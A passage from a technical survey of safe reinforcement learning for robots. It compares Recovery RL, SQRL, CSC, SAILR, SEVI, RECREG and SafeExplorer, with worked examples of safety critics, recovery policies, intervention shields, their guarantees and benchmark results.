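Take the settings from one of their simpler navigation tasks, $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}} = 0.3$. A robot stands near an obstacle that lies between it and its goal, and the task policy proposes driving ahead. Suppose this has a 10% chance of causing a collision at the next step, where the risk value would be 1. Otherwise the robot ends up beside the obstacle, where the critic puts the risk at 0.35. The value of driving ahead is then

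$$0.8 \times (0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.35) = 0.332.$$

This exceeds 0.3, so the robot doesn't drive ahead. The recovery policy proposes backing away to a place with a risk value of 0.1. That action has a value of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the robot carries it out.

If the chance of a collision had been 5% or 4%, driving ahead would have scored 0.306 or 0.301, both just too high. At 3% it would have scored 0.296 and passed. Small errors in the critic can therefore reverse the decision when the score is near the threshold.

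The recovery action does not have to pass the test. If every available action scores above 0.3, the recovery policy still acts and tries to find the least dangerous one. The rule reduces risk as far as the recovery policy can, but it does not guarantee safety.

### The algorithm

Before the robot starts its task, people collect data that show how violations happen. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the agent at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For a task with blocks, they guided a gripper towards the target and added noise to its movements so that it would knock blocks over. These records don't need to show any successes at the task. The algorithm then runs as follows:

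1. Train the safety critic and the recovery policy on the offline data.
2. At each step, let the task policy propose an action.
3. Compute the action's risk value. Carry out the proposal if the value is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$, and the recovery policy's action if it is higher.
4. Observe the reward, the next state and whether a violation occurred.
5. Store the step in two datasets. The task policy's dataset lists the action it proposed, and the recovery dataset lists the action the robot carried out.
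6. Update the task policy on the first dataset, and the recovery policy and safety critic on the second.
7. After a violation, or at the end of the task, reset the environment and start a new episode.

The recovery policy has two versions. The model-free version directly learns which action minimises the critic's estimate. The planning version learns a model of how actions change the state, then uses it to search for a sequence of actions with low total risk over the next 5 to 15 steps.

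The task policy learns through Soft Actor-Critic, a standard off-policy algorithm that explores by choosing actions partly at random. Recovery RL adds no optimism about unfamiliar actions. It trains two copies of each critic and uses the lower estimate for reward and the higher one for risk. The task policy can explore freely because the switching rule catches its risky proposals.

### Why the task policy might never learn

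Step 5 addresses a form of stagnation that Thananjeyan and colleagues foresaw. For example, the reward for the robot at the obstacle might be minus its distance from the goal. The task policy estimates a total future reward of −40 for driving ahead and −50 for going around, so it proposes driving ahead. The recovery policy backs the robot away instead.

If the task policy's dataset lists "back away" as the action, the task policy learns only what backing away does. Its estimate for driving ahead stays at −40 because no record contains that action. It therefore proposes driving ahead every time it returns, so the robot stays safe but never reaches the goal.

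Even learners prone to the hot stove effect correct their overestimates of an action's value, because they keep trying the action. If the action is blocked, the learner never sees its results, so an overestimate can last forever.

Relabelling restores the correction by recording "drive ahead" as the action in the task policy's dataset, followed by the state and reward that the robot got from backing away. The task policy learns that proposing to drive ahead here moves it away from the goal. Once its estimate for driving ahead falls below −50, it proposes going around. In effect, the recovery policy becomes part of the task policy's environment, where proposing a dangerous action has the consequences of the recovery action. The recovery dataset keeps the true actions because the safety critic has to learn what each action does.

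Relabelling does not directly penalise the task policy for proposing dangerous actions. If the recovery action helps with the task, the task policy may learn to trigger it by proposing dangerous actions. It would then be unsafe to deploy without the recovery policy.

### Six simulations and a surgical robot

Thananjeyan and colleagues ran six simulated tasks with ten random seeds each. In three of them, a point moves across a plane towards a goal and must not touch obstacles or walls. A fourth is a maze in which the agent sees only images. In Object Extraction, a gripper has to lift a red block without toppling any blocks, and in a harder version the gripper must also avoid a moving arm. They also used a da Vinci surgical robot, which worked from overhead camera images and had to bring its tool within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. They ran each algorithm on the robot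 three times.

The Recovery RL paper compares its method with an unconstrained learner and five constrained baselines. One baseline subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation. The other four use the same pretrained safety critic as Recovery RL but train a single policy with it. One of these uses an adjustable penalty, another uses a penalty that fades to zero, a third subtracts the estimated risk from the reward, and the fourth, SQRL, adds a filter that resamples risky actions.

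The main measure was the ratio of successes to violations, with 1 added to each to avoid division by zero:

$$\frac{\text{successes so far} + 1}{\text{violations so far} + 1}.$$

Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and 3 times on the surgical robot, where it was compared only with the unconstrained learner and the adjustable penalty. In the two Object Extraction tasks, only the planning version did this well, perhaps because planning compensates for errors in the critic.

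The separate counts show that caution did not usually reduce the number of successes. Recovery RL succeeded about as often as the best baseline, or more often, in every simulated task except the one with the moving arm, and the baselines generally had many more violations.

### What the ratio hides

An agent that never moves has no successes and no violations, so its ratio is 1. An agent with 50 successes and 60 violations has a ratio of 0.84, so a researcher who looked only at this number would prefer the agent that never moves.

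The ratio also doesn't show how many violations occurred or when. An agent with 99 successes and 9 violations gets the same ratio of 10 as one with 999 successes and 99 violations. Those 99 violations might all have come in the first hour of training, or they might still be occurring at the end, and only in the second case do they predict violations in deployment.

The count also excludes the violations in the offline data. For Object Extraction, 363 of the 20,000 recorded transitions (single steps from one state to the next) contained violating states. For the surgical robot, 649 of 6,000 did, and those collisions happened on the real machine.

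Suppose two methods each have 999 successes on Object Extraction, one with 9 violations during training and the other with 99. The first has ten times the second's ratio. If both also count the 363 violating transitions, the advantage shrinks to about 24%. This calculation is harsh, since people supervised the collection and could reuse such data for other tasks. But a user who wants to know how often the robot will hit something before training ends needs the full count.

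### Which parts matter

The researchers removed parts of the algorithm one at a time on Object Extraction. It performed much worse without pretraining. Performance dropped much less without further updates to the critic and recovery policy during the task. Without relabelling, the agent rarely succeeded, which matches their earlier concern about stagnation.

The algorithm still did well with 1,000 offline transitions instead of 20,000, and its performance fell sharply only with fewer than 1,000. If violations were as common in the smaller dataset as in the full one, it contained only about 18 violating transitions. Some experience of violations before training seems essential in this task, but a small amount can be enough.

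They also checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred:

| Task | Model-free recovery | Planning recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Object Extraction | 95% | 98% |
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Image Maze | 72% | 58% |
| Object Extraction with moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | not run |

In most tasks the critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy failed to avert it. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because the same signal could be used to call a human supervisor when recovery is hard to learn. However, a high percentage does not prove that the recovery policy was at fault. If the critic reacts one step before an unavoidable collision, the recovery policy is still counted as active in the table. In the maze, even an accurate critic would trigger recovery at most two steps before an inevitable collision, which may also be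 too late for a person to intervene.

The surgical robot was the only physical machine in the study, and the one where mistakes had the most serious consequences. The critic failed to detect the danger there every time, so it would not have called a human supervisor either.

### A driving test without pretraining

*SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared Recovery RL with four other methods on two simulated driving tasks. In MetaDrive, a car follows a route through traffic and incurs a cost at each step where it collides or leaves the road. In SpeedLimit, the car earns reward for driving forward and incurs a cost whenever it exceeds 1.5 metres per second.

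| Method | MetaDrive success rate | MetaDrive cost per episode | SpeedLimit cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery RL | 0.78 | 14.2 | 187 |
| Safety Layer | 0.73 | 12.9 | 76 |
| Adjustable penalty | 0.74 | 9.2 | 7.3 |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 0.68 | 3.3 | 7.8 |
| Exact Penalty Optimization | 0.73 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

Safety Layer corrects each action so that its predicted immediate cost stays within the limit. Feasible Actor-Critic learns a separate penalty for each state, while Exact Penalty Optimization, Zhang and colleagues' own method, uses one large fixed penalty. Recovery RL had the highest cost in both tasks and the highest success rate in traffic, though its lead in success rate was within the statistical uncertainty. It did not stagnate, but it did little to keep the car safe.

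Zhang and colleagues tested an incomplete version of the algorithm, without the pretraining that had proved critical in the earlier ablation. They also let episodes continue after a violation, because ending them made it too hard for the car to learn to drive.

They suspect that errors in the safety critic caused the poor result. The second change may have contributed, because they kept the original equation for the critic. When $c_t$ is 1, the equation gives a risk of 1 whatever happens next. So if a speeding car needs several steps to get back under the limit, braking and accelerating get the same value at first, and the recovery policy has no reason to brake. The equation suits crashes that end an episode better than violations the agent can recover from.

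### Stuck at the border

*Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) describes another way a similar pair of policies can get stuck. When an obstacle stands between the robot and its target, the task policy drives towards the target until the recovery policy takes over and pushes the robot back. The task policy then regains control and drives forward again. This cycle can repeat indefinitely at the edge of the recovery zone, and the paper reports that it occurred even after training had converged.

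The task policy receives an additional reward bonus in risky situations. The bonus is proportional to a smooth function of the estimated risk, multiplied by the dot product of the task action and the recovery action. If the recovery action is straight back, driving forward earns a negative bonus, moving sideways earns none, and retreating earns a positive one. This makes driving forward less attractive than moving sideways, which the robot needs to do to get around the obstacle.

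Wang and colleagues then switched the recovery policy off and tested the trained task policies alone. The policy trained without the bonus had a reward of 23.7 and a cost of 8.0. With two versions of the bonus, the cost fell to 4.3 and 5.8, while the reward fell only to 22.2 and 22.6. The bonus therefore made the task policy safer even without the recovery policy. Wang and colleagues did not count how often robots got stuck, so the evidence that the bonus also resolves the standoff is indirect.

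### Guarantees and their conditions

Thananjeyan and colleagues gave only an informal argument that learning would work. If the critic and recovery policy stop changing after pretraining, the task policy faces an ordinary, fixed environment and the usual theory applies, but in practice both keep changing.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) supplies proofs for a related algorithm, which also has a task policy and a second policy for emergencies, called the backup policy. Recovery RL's critic estimates the risk of an action if the composite policy continues afterwards, including any risks that the task policy takes later, whereas RECREG estimates the risk if the backup policy takes over for good. Suppose an action leads to a ledge, where the chance of a fall is 1% if the backup policy takes control at once and 20% if the task policy keeps exploring. With a 10% threshold, Recovery RL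 blocks the action and RECREG allows it. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that Recovery RL can therefore intervene unnecessarily.

To guarantee safety, RECREG divides a total probability of violation $\varepsilon$, set by the user, into allowances $\varepsilon_t$ for each step that add up to at most $\varepsilon$. The task policy may act at step $t$ only if the risk of following the backup policy afterwards is below $\varepsilon_t$. This limits the total risk because, after the last step at which the task policy acts, the remaining risk is below that step's allowance, and the earlier allowances cover the risks before it. The proof makes no assumption about the task policy, so the guarantee holds however recklessly that policy explores.

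The guarantee has several conditions:

- The backup policy must already be safe enough from every starting state, with a risk below $\varepsilon$.
- A dangerous action must reveal its danger within a known, finite number of steps.
- The algorithm must be able to calculate the risk correctly. If it knows the environment's transition probabilities, the guarantee holds from the start of training. If it has to estimate them, it needs enough visits to every action in every state.

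The required number of visits to each state-action pair grows with $(H/\varepsilon')^2\,|S|$, where $H$ is the number of steps to look ahead, $\varepsilon'$ is the permitted error and $|S|$ is the number of states. With 10 steps, an error of 0.01 and 100 states, this is 100 million visits per pair, before constants and a logarithmic factor. These pairs include the dangerous ones, so the proof does not show how to avoid violations in an unknown environment while the agent is still gathering data.

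Strict budgets can also cause stagnation. Dividing a total risk of 5% equally over 1,000 steps allows 0.005% per step, and the task policy might rarely act. Goodall and Belardinelli say equal division is typically too conservative, so they deduct only each action's immediate risk from the budget and carry the rest forward.

RECREG also replaces relabelling. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that if the safety check wrongly lets dangerous actions through early on, the task policy may learn to value them and keep proposing them later. They therefore assign every blocked action a value of zero, and prove that the task policy converges to the best policy among those the safety check permits. The proof requires rewards that are never negative, so that zero is the worst possible value. In Object Extraction, where the agent gets −1 per step until it lifts the block, zero would make blocked actions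 look best, so a designer would have to shift the rewards first.

In tests on small environments with ten seeds each, RECREG almost always met the required safety probability, and most of its failures were in the larger of these environments. Recovery RL and the other baselines met it less consistently, and when they did, their returns were often lower.

For larger problems, Goodall and Belardinelli combine RECREG with a learned neural model of the environment, so the guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. On the Safety Gym task PointGoal2, this version had a violation rate of 0.021, compared with 0.188 for an unconstrained agent, but its return was 7.9 instead of 20.6. On an easier version of the task, it lost less return (17.3 instead of 22.2), and its violation rate was 0.005 instead of 0.056.

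### When recovery itself fails

Relabelling suits off-policy algorithms such as Soft Actor-Critic. On-policy algorithms such as PPO learn only from the current policy's own behaviour, and many researchers use them to train walking robots. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, argue that treating a recovery policy's steps as the task policy's own biases PPO's updates. Their algorithm removes those steps from the policy update but keeps their effect on the total reward:

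$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{t} \mathbb{1}[s_t \in \mathcal{R}]\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)\, r(\tau)\Big].$$

Here $J$ is the expected return of the two policies together, $\mathcal{R}$ is the region in which the task policy $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, has control, and $r(\tau)$ is the return of the whole episode. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it. If the task policy leaves the region and the recovery policy then fails, the low return still counts against the action that left the region. This gradient is provably unbiased for any fixed recovery policy, though the full algorithm adds approximations.

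One addition is imitation. SafeExplorer trains the task policy to copy recovery actions, but only from recoveries that succeeded. This matters most when the recovery policy is unreliable. Daneshmand and colleagues measured how often recovery succeeded on three simulated walking robots, using states that a trained policy had reached, and counted all falls during training over ten seeds:

| Robot | Recovery succeeds | Falls, PPO alone | Falls, Recovery RL port | Falls, SafeExplorer |
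|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 97–100% | 3,899 | 1,298 | 15 |
| Go1 | 97–100% | 17,458 | 1,753 | 830 |
| Ant | 70–91% | 37,600 | 51,987 | 866 |

On the four-legged Ant, the tested version of Recovery RL had more falls than PPO with no recovery policy. It also learned almost nothing, earning a reward of 76, compared with 259 for PPO and 2,698 for SafeExplorer. When recovery often fails and the task policy doesn't learn to avoid the states that require it, the robot keeps returning to those states. The full SafeExplorer algorithm reached the success threshold on all ten seeds, while variants without the rule that selects only successful recoveries for imitation reached it on at most two.

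The port keeps the relabelling from the original Recovery RL, but it runs inside PPO and replaces the learned safety critic with a hand-designed safe region. The comparison therefore shows that relabelling works badly in this on-policy setting, but it is only weak evidence about the original algorithm.

SafeExplorer's fall counts also leave out the falls that happen while training the recovery policy. Without those, it has about 255 times fewer falls than PPO on HalfCheetah, 43 times fewer on Ant and 21 times fewer on Go1. Counting them all against a single run lowers these ratios to 21.3, 2.0 and 2.8. Reusing the recovery policy in later runs spreads the training falls over more runs, much as reusing offline violations would for Recovery RL.

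A bad enough recovery policy is worse than none. On another simulated robot, Walker2D, weak recovery controllers led to about three times as many falls as PPO alone and prevented the robot from learning its task. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring a recovery policy's success rate before task training begins.

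## Safety critics and intervention rules that block risky actions

Even a good recovery policy is useless unless the safety critic triggers it in time. In the Recovery RL experiments on a surgical robot, every collision occurred after the safety critic failed to detect the danger. A critic can also flag harmless actions as dangerous. Missed dangers cause accidents that engineers notice, but false alarms only keep the agent from acting, so they never appear in a count of violations.

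### Learning about danger in an easier setting

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) presents SQRL, an algorithm with two phases. In pre-training, the agent practises an easy task in a setting where people can tolerate failures, such as a simulator, and a critic learns which actions lead to failure. The designer only has to supply a signal that marks failures such as falls. In fine-tuning, the agent learns a harder task while a filter uses the pre-trained critic to block risky actions.

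SQRL's critic estimates the same discounted failure probability as Recovery RL's, but SQRL has no recovery policy. Its filter draws several actions from the agent's policy, discards those that are too risky, and picks from the rest according to their probability under the policy. If none passes, it takes the least risky one. Srinivasan and colleagues observed that these last-resort actions usually steady the robot but limit the reward it can earn in the rest of the episode.

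The critic's training data must include failures, but a critic trained on all past episodes becomes too pessimistic. Suppose a careful step has a 2% risk of a fall if the robot stays careful afterwards. Early in training, the policy is nearly random, and the robot falls 60% of the time after the same step. A critic trained on those early episodes will rate the step as dangerous. SQRL therefore trains the critic on recent episodes in which the filter was active. During pre-training, it also selects actions just below the threshold, because those give the most information about where the boundary lies.

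Even so, the early critic rejected most safe actions, including ones that would have raised the reward. To get around this, Srinivasan and colleagues had to depart from their theory and compute the critic's training targets with actions from the unfiltered policy.

SQRL was tested on three simulated tasks. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell in about 1% of the time during fine-tuning. A four-legged robot pre-trained to walk at 0.3 metres per second fell about 5% of the time while learning to walk at 0.4. An unconstrained learner with the same pre-training fell about three times as often and learned less steadily, because falls cut its episodes short. These rates exclude failures during pre-training, which lasted half a million steps for the walking robot.

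The third task shows that the filter can reduce performance. A robot hand that had practised turning a cube by a quarter turn had to turn it an eighth further. With SQRL, it dropped the cube less often than with any other method, but it performed worse than the unconstrained learner. Srinivasan and colleagues call the policy overly cautious. The longer turn probably requires hand positions that were rare in the critic's training data. SQRL's fine-tuning algorithm, as published, updates the policy but not the critic, so success at the new task could not correct the critic's estimates.

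The safety proof assumes this situation does not occur. It requires the pre-training data to cover every state and action that comes up in fine-tuning, which will often not hold for a harder task. It also requires exact risk estimates and at least one safe action in every safe state.

### Raising the estimate for unfamiliar actions

A critic is least reliable on actions that its data don't contain. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, try to make sure that its errors there are on the cautious side. Their algorithm, CSC, needs no pre-training. It trains the critic $Q$ by minimising

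$$w\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim D}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

$D$ is the set of recorded steps, $\pi$ is the current policy, $y$ is the usual target from the safety-critic equation, and $w$ is a weight. The squared term fits the critic to the data. The term in brackets lowers the estimated risk of recorded actions and raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose. These two effects cancel if the policy chooses the same actions as those recorded.

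For a critic that stores a separate value for each action, the minimum is easy to calculate:

$$Q(s,a)=y+w\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right),$$

where $\beta(a\mid s)$ is the action's share of the records in that state. Suppose the data suggest a risk of 2% and $w$ is 0.05. If the policy chooses the action half the time but it makes up only a tenth of the records, the estimate rises to 0.02 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.22. If it makes up half the records, the estimate stays at 0.02. For an action that is more common in the records than in the policy, the estimate falls. The critic therefore overestimates risk on average over the policy's choices, but not for every action.

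While the agent gathers data, a filter draws up to 100 actions and picks the least risky one that passes a risk threshold. If none passes, it picks the least risky overall. The threshold is $(1-\gamma)(\chi-\hat V)$, where $\chi$ is the permitted probability of failure per episode and $\hat V$ is the failure rate in the previous batch of episodes. With a discount $\gamma$ of 0.99, a limit of 3% and a recent failure rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. If the recent rate was above 3%, the threshold is negative, so no probability can pass and the agent always takes the least risky action it draws.

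### The failure bound and its cost in learning speed

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy's failure probability after each update is at most

$$\chi+\zeta+B-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{where}\quad B=\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\zeta$ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and $\Delta$ is the critic's average overestimate. The term $B$ accounts for the change of policy. It depends on $\delta$, which limits the size of an update, and $\epsilon_C$, the largest change in expected risk that the new policy's choices could cause in any state. If $\Delta$ is large enough to cancel both $\zeta$ and $B$, the failure probability stays within the limit $\chi$.

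The bound is too loose to be of much use for the experiments. With their settings, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, $B$ is about 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$. The algorithm cannot calculate $\epsilon_C$ before an update, and the only value sure to be large enough is 2, which makes $B$ about 2,800. Cancelling $B$ would require the critic to overestimate by 28 on average, but the algorithm caps the critic's estimates at 1. The formula shows that smaller updates and a more pessimistic critic both help, but it doesn't guarantee any particular failure rate.

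A companion result concerns learning speed. After $T$ updates, the policy's return falls short of the best return by at most

$$\frac{\log|A|}{\eta T}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2T}+\frac{K\sum_t\lambda_t}{\eta T},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda_t$ the adjustable fine for risk at update $t$. An unconstrained learner has only the first two terms. The third is the price of the constraint, and its factor $K$ grows as $\chi$ gets stricter. If the sum of the fines stays bounded, the whole expression shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, so the constraint slows learning but does not stop it.

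In theory, more overestimation improves this bound, but Bharadhwaj and colleagues warn that in practice no action would then pass the filter and the agent would stop acting. The limit of 100 draws prevents this by letting through an action that failed the check. This breaks the guarantee early in training, when the critic is least accurate.

In five simulated tasks with four random seeds each, CSC cut the failure rate during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods. Its rewards were similar to or better than those of the other methods, including an unconstrained learner. Stricter limits on the failure rate led to fewer failures but slower learning. Even with a limit of zero, the agent had quite a few failures at the start, because an agent that starts without data has to fail a few times to learn to recognize failure. The failure rate dropped below the chosen limits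 only after about 500 episodes. In a car navigation task, 1,000 labelled examples of safe and unsafe states noticeably reduced the failures.

### Comparing an action with the backup policy

SQRL and CSC both block actions by their absolute risk. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, argue that this is too conservative in states where the backup policy is not safe either. Their algorithm, SAILR, overrides an action $a$ only if

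$$\bar Q(s,a)-\bar Q(s,\mu)>\eta.$$

The advantage is the estimated risk if the agent takes the action and the backup policy $\mu$ then takes over, minus the risk if the backup policy acts straight away. The designer sets the margin $\eta$.

A robot on a steep slope might have a 30% chance of falling under its backup policy and a 31% chance if it drives on. A rule with an absolute limit of 10% blocks driving on, although the backup is hardly safer. SAILR with a margin of 0.05 allows it because the added risk is only one percentage point. On flat ground, where the backup policy's risk is 1%, the absolute rule allows an action with a 9% risk, but SAILR overrides it because it is eight percentage points riskier than the backup.

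After an override, the backup policy steers the robot to safety, but in the learner's data the episode ends there with a penalty of −1. Other rewards in this setting are never negative, so ending early is always bad. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO then learns to avoid overrides, and engineers can deploy the learned policy without the shield. Recovery RL's task policy, by contrast, may come to depend on its recovery policy.

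The penalty only works if the learner can always avoid it. Suppose one path earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state where the shield overrides every action, while the alternative earns nothing. With a penalty of 1 and a discount of 0.9, the path is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the learner takes it. The shield intervenes every time in training but is absent in deployment. The advantage rule prevents this problem as long as the margin is not negative. The least risky action in a state can't be riskier than the backup policy, so the rule always allows at least one action.

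Wagener and colleagues probably saw this failure in a test on a simulated running robot that had to keep part of its body within a certain height range. One shield checked only whether the next step would take the robot outside a slightly narrower range. It prevented all violations during training, but the learned policy was consistently unsafe without the shield. The researchers think the likely cause was states in which the shield allowed no action. Policies trained with a shield that planned 16 steps ahead stayed safe without it.

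### SAILR's guarantees with and without the shield

During training, the discounted failure probability of the shielded agent is at most

$$\bar Q(d_0,\mu)+\frac{\min\{\sigma+\eta,\,2\gamma\}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\bar Q(d_0,\mu)$ is the backup policy's estimated risk from the starting states and $\sigma$ measures how far the risk estimates fall short of being cautious. If the margin and $\sigma$ are both zero, the agent is as safe as this estimate for the backup policy, whatever actions the learner proposes. The backup policy has to be safe only from the start, not from every state. In deployment without the shield, the bound grows by $\varepsilon$, the amount by which the learned policy falls short of the best possible return in the penalised problem.

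The margin's effect on the safety bound accumulates because the agent can use the margin at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a margin of 0.01 adds 1 to a bound on a probability, which makes the bound uninformative. Two versions in the experiments had margins of 0.08 and 0.2, so neither had a useful theoretical guarantee. The versions with a zero margin could have a meaningful guarantee if their risk estimates were accurate.

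The reward guarantee compares the learned policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi^*$:

$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P(\pi^*)+\varepsilon.$$

$P(\pi^*)$ is the discounted probability that the shield would override $\pi^*$ at some point. If the shield would often override the best policy, the learner's return can be much lower than that policy's, because its episodes stop at each override and it gets no data on the rewards that would have followed. With a discount of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100. If the override probability is 10%, the bound allows a loss of up to 20. At 50%, the bound gives no guarantee because it allows a loss of 100.

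A shield can override a safe policy because its risk estimate assumes that the backup policy takes over after the next action. For example, a cyclist crossing a narrow plank is safe if they keep riding but would fall if the backup policy braked. The estimated risk of riding onto the plank is therefore high, so the shield blocks it and the learner never finds out what is on the other side.

The guarantee also holds for comparison policies that the shield never overrides, so a well-trained learner does about as well as the best of them. That policy may still be very poor if the shield permits little more than standing still.

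In a simple navigation task, SAILR had higher returns, safer deployment and fewer training violations than Constrained Policy Optimization, an adjustable-penalty method and a variant of CSC. On the running robot, it had orders of magnitude fewer training violations than these methods and similar deployment returns to Constrained Policy Optimization. But SAILR started with more help than the other methods, with a working backup policy and either a model of the robot or, in one version, risk estimates from 10 million simulated examples spread over all states and actions. When the model had half the robot's true mass and its cost signal registered only actual violations, safety and returns both got worse. Using a cost that rose gradually near the boundary largely fixed both problems.

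### Blocking when the critic lacks evidence

A single risk estimate does not distinguish an action that is known to be fairly risky from one that nobody has tried. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, use a critic that estimates both the risk and its own epistemic uncertainty. A recovery policy takes over if either one reaches its threshold:

$$\hat Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\ge\tau_{\text{risk}}\quad\text{or}\quad\sigma^2_{\text{epi}}(s,a)\ge\tau_{\text{epi}}.$$

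The network outputs $\nu$, $b$ and $k$, which give an uncertainty of $b/(\nu(k-1))$. Here $\nu$ measures the strength of the evidence, roughly as a count of relevant examples, and $b$ and $k$ describe the noise in them. The experiment on a real robot used thresholds of 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty. Suppose the critic predicts a risk of 0.1, with $b$ = 2 and $k$ = 3. If $\nu$ is 2, the recovery policy takes over because the uncertainty is 0.5, but if $\nu$ is 4, the uncertainty falls to 0.25 and the action goes ahead. Training penalises the network for outputting a high $\nu$ when its prediction is wrong.

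Shithil and Liu set both thresholds before learning began, using 50 successful and 50 failed attempts. For each task, they trained the recovery policy on 150 to 200 demonstrations of people guiding the robot away from near-failures. The two simulated tasks were pulling the middle block out of a stack and carrying a nut to a peg. In the real-world task, a robot arm had to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or touching forbidden parts of a motherboard.

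| Method | Blocks: success / unsafe events | Nut: success / unsafe events | USB: success / unsafe events |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.67 / 270 | 0.52 / 450 | 0.71 / 56 |
| SQRL-style critic with recovery | 0.75 / 220 | 0.61 / 358 | 0.68 / 35 |
| SEVI, risk threshold only | 0.77 / 234 | 0.63 / 360 | 0.66 / 32 |
| SEVI, both thresholds | 0.81 / 154 | 0.67 / 310 | 0.83 / 15 |

Success refers to the final policy, and unsafe events are the average number per training run. Compared with the SQRL-style baseline, SEVI had 30.0% fewer unsafe events with the blocks, 13.4% fewer with the nut and 57.1% fewer with the USB connector. The baseline used the same recovery policy as SEVI, so the difference comes from the decision about when to intervene. SEVI with only the risk threshold did about as well as the baseline, so nearly all of the improvement came from the uncertainty threshold. The USB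 result comes from three training sessions of three hours each, but the gap is much larger than the variation between sessions.

SEVI's extra reason to intervene also increased the success rate, perhaps because SEVI raised fewer false alarms. When Shithil and Liu added distracting objects and moved the cables in the USB task, SEVI wrongly flagged 9% of safe attempts, compared with 35% for the SQRL-style critic. An additional threshold can't reduce false alarms by itself, but it may allow a looser threshold for risk. The robot also began with 50 successful demonstrations, so it did not have to discover the solution through unfamiliar actions.

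SEVI still missed 43% of the unsafe attempts in that changed setting, and Shithil and Liu offer no formal guarantee.

### The cost of blocking unfamiliar actions

Blocking every unfamiliar action protects the agent from unknown dangers, but it also stops the critic from learning that some of those actions are safe. If the filter wrongly allows an action, the failures that follow will correct the critic, but a wrongly blocked action produces no data, so the critic's overestimate of its danger remains, which is another case of the hot stove effect.

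Suppose an action has a true risk of 1%, the critic estimates it at 15%, and the limit is 10%. If the filter always blocks the action and the critic learns nothing from similar ones, the estimate will still be 15% after a million steps. Showing with 95% confidence that an action's risk is below 10% takes 29 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299, so a stricter limit requires more trials of actions that the critic rates as too risky.

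In CSC's formula, the risk estimate for an unfamiliar action falls only when that action makes up a larger share of the records, but the filter keeps that share small. Shithil and Liu trained SEVI's critic on 10%, 50% and then all of 200 recorded attempts in one failure-prone region of the USB task, and the critic's uncertainty about that region fell steadily. More data would therefore allow more actions, but the robot cannot collect those data itself if the recovery policy takes over each time.

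A cautious policy is a poor source of training data for a safety critic because it may rarely take actions that the critic has to judge in deployment. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a critic that learns only from the actions of a policy trained to stay safe. If that policy never grasps a bag, the critic sees hardly any examples of dragging the bag across a table.

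Teaching an agent to avoid interventions can hide flaws in what it learns. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) adds a training term that pulls the policy towards the actions its filter would choose. This reduces interventions, but if the filter wrongly blocks a safe action, the policy learns to stop proposing it. In a landing task in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), the shield intervened based on the craft's descent speed and height. Agents trained with two different methods both learned to avoid interventions, but only one learned to land, while the other stayed away from the ground.

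A falling intervention rate can mean either that the agent has become skilled or that it has stopped pursuing its goal. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) test for the difference in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. Their agent has to reach a goal in a space with walls and a block. In the 109 of 150 episodes where the start and the goal are on the same side of the block, they count how often the agent reaches the goal before touching anything, and how often it has neither reached the goal nor touched anything after 60 actions.

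## Optimism and gradual risk aversion in learning tail-risk policies

The methods in this section look for a policy with a high CVaR of total return rather than filtering out risky actions, but they drop some of their risk aversion during training. This can help both a learner that never finds the better behaviour and one that repeatedly finds it but discards the evidence.

### Shifting probability to the best outcome

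Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, try to make a risk-averse agent find good behaviour sooner. Their agent estimates the whole distribution of returns for each action. It makes each distribution more favourable, computes the CVaR of the result, and picks the action with the highest value. If $F(x)$ is the estimated probability of a return of at most $x$, and the agent has tried the action $n$ times in that state, the optimistic version is

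$$\tilde F(x)=\max\Big(F(x)-\frac{c}{\sqrt n},\;0\Big)\qquad\text{for } V_{\min}\le x<V_{\max}.$$

$V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest possible returns, and $c$ sets the strength of the optimism. Lowering $F$ moves probability to $V_{\max}$, taking it from the worst returns first.

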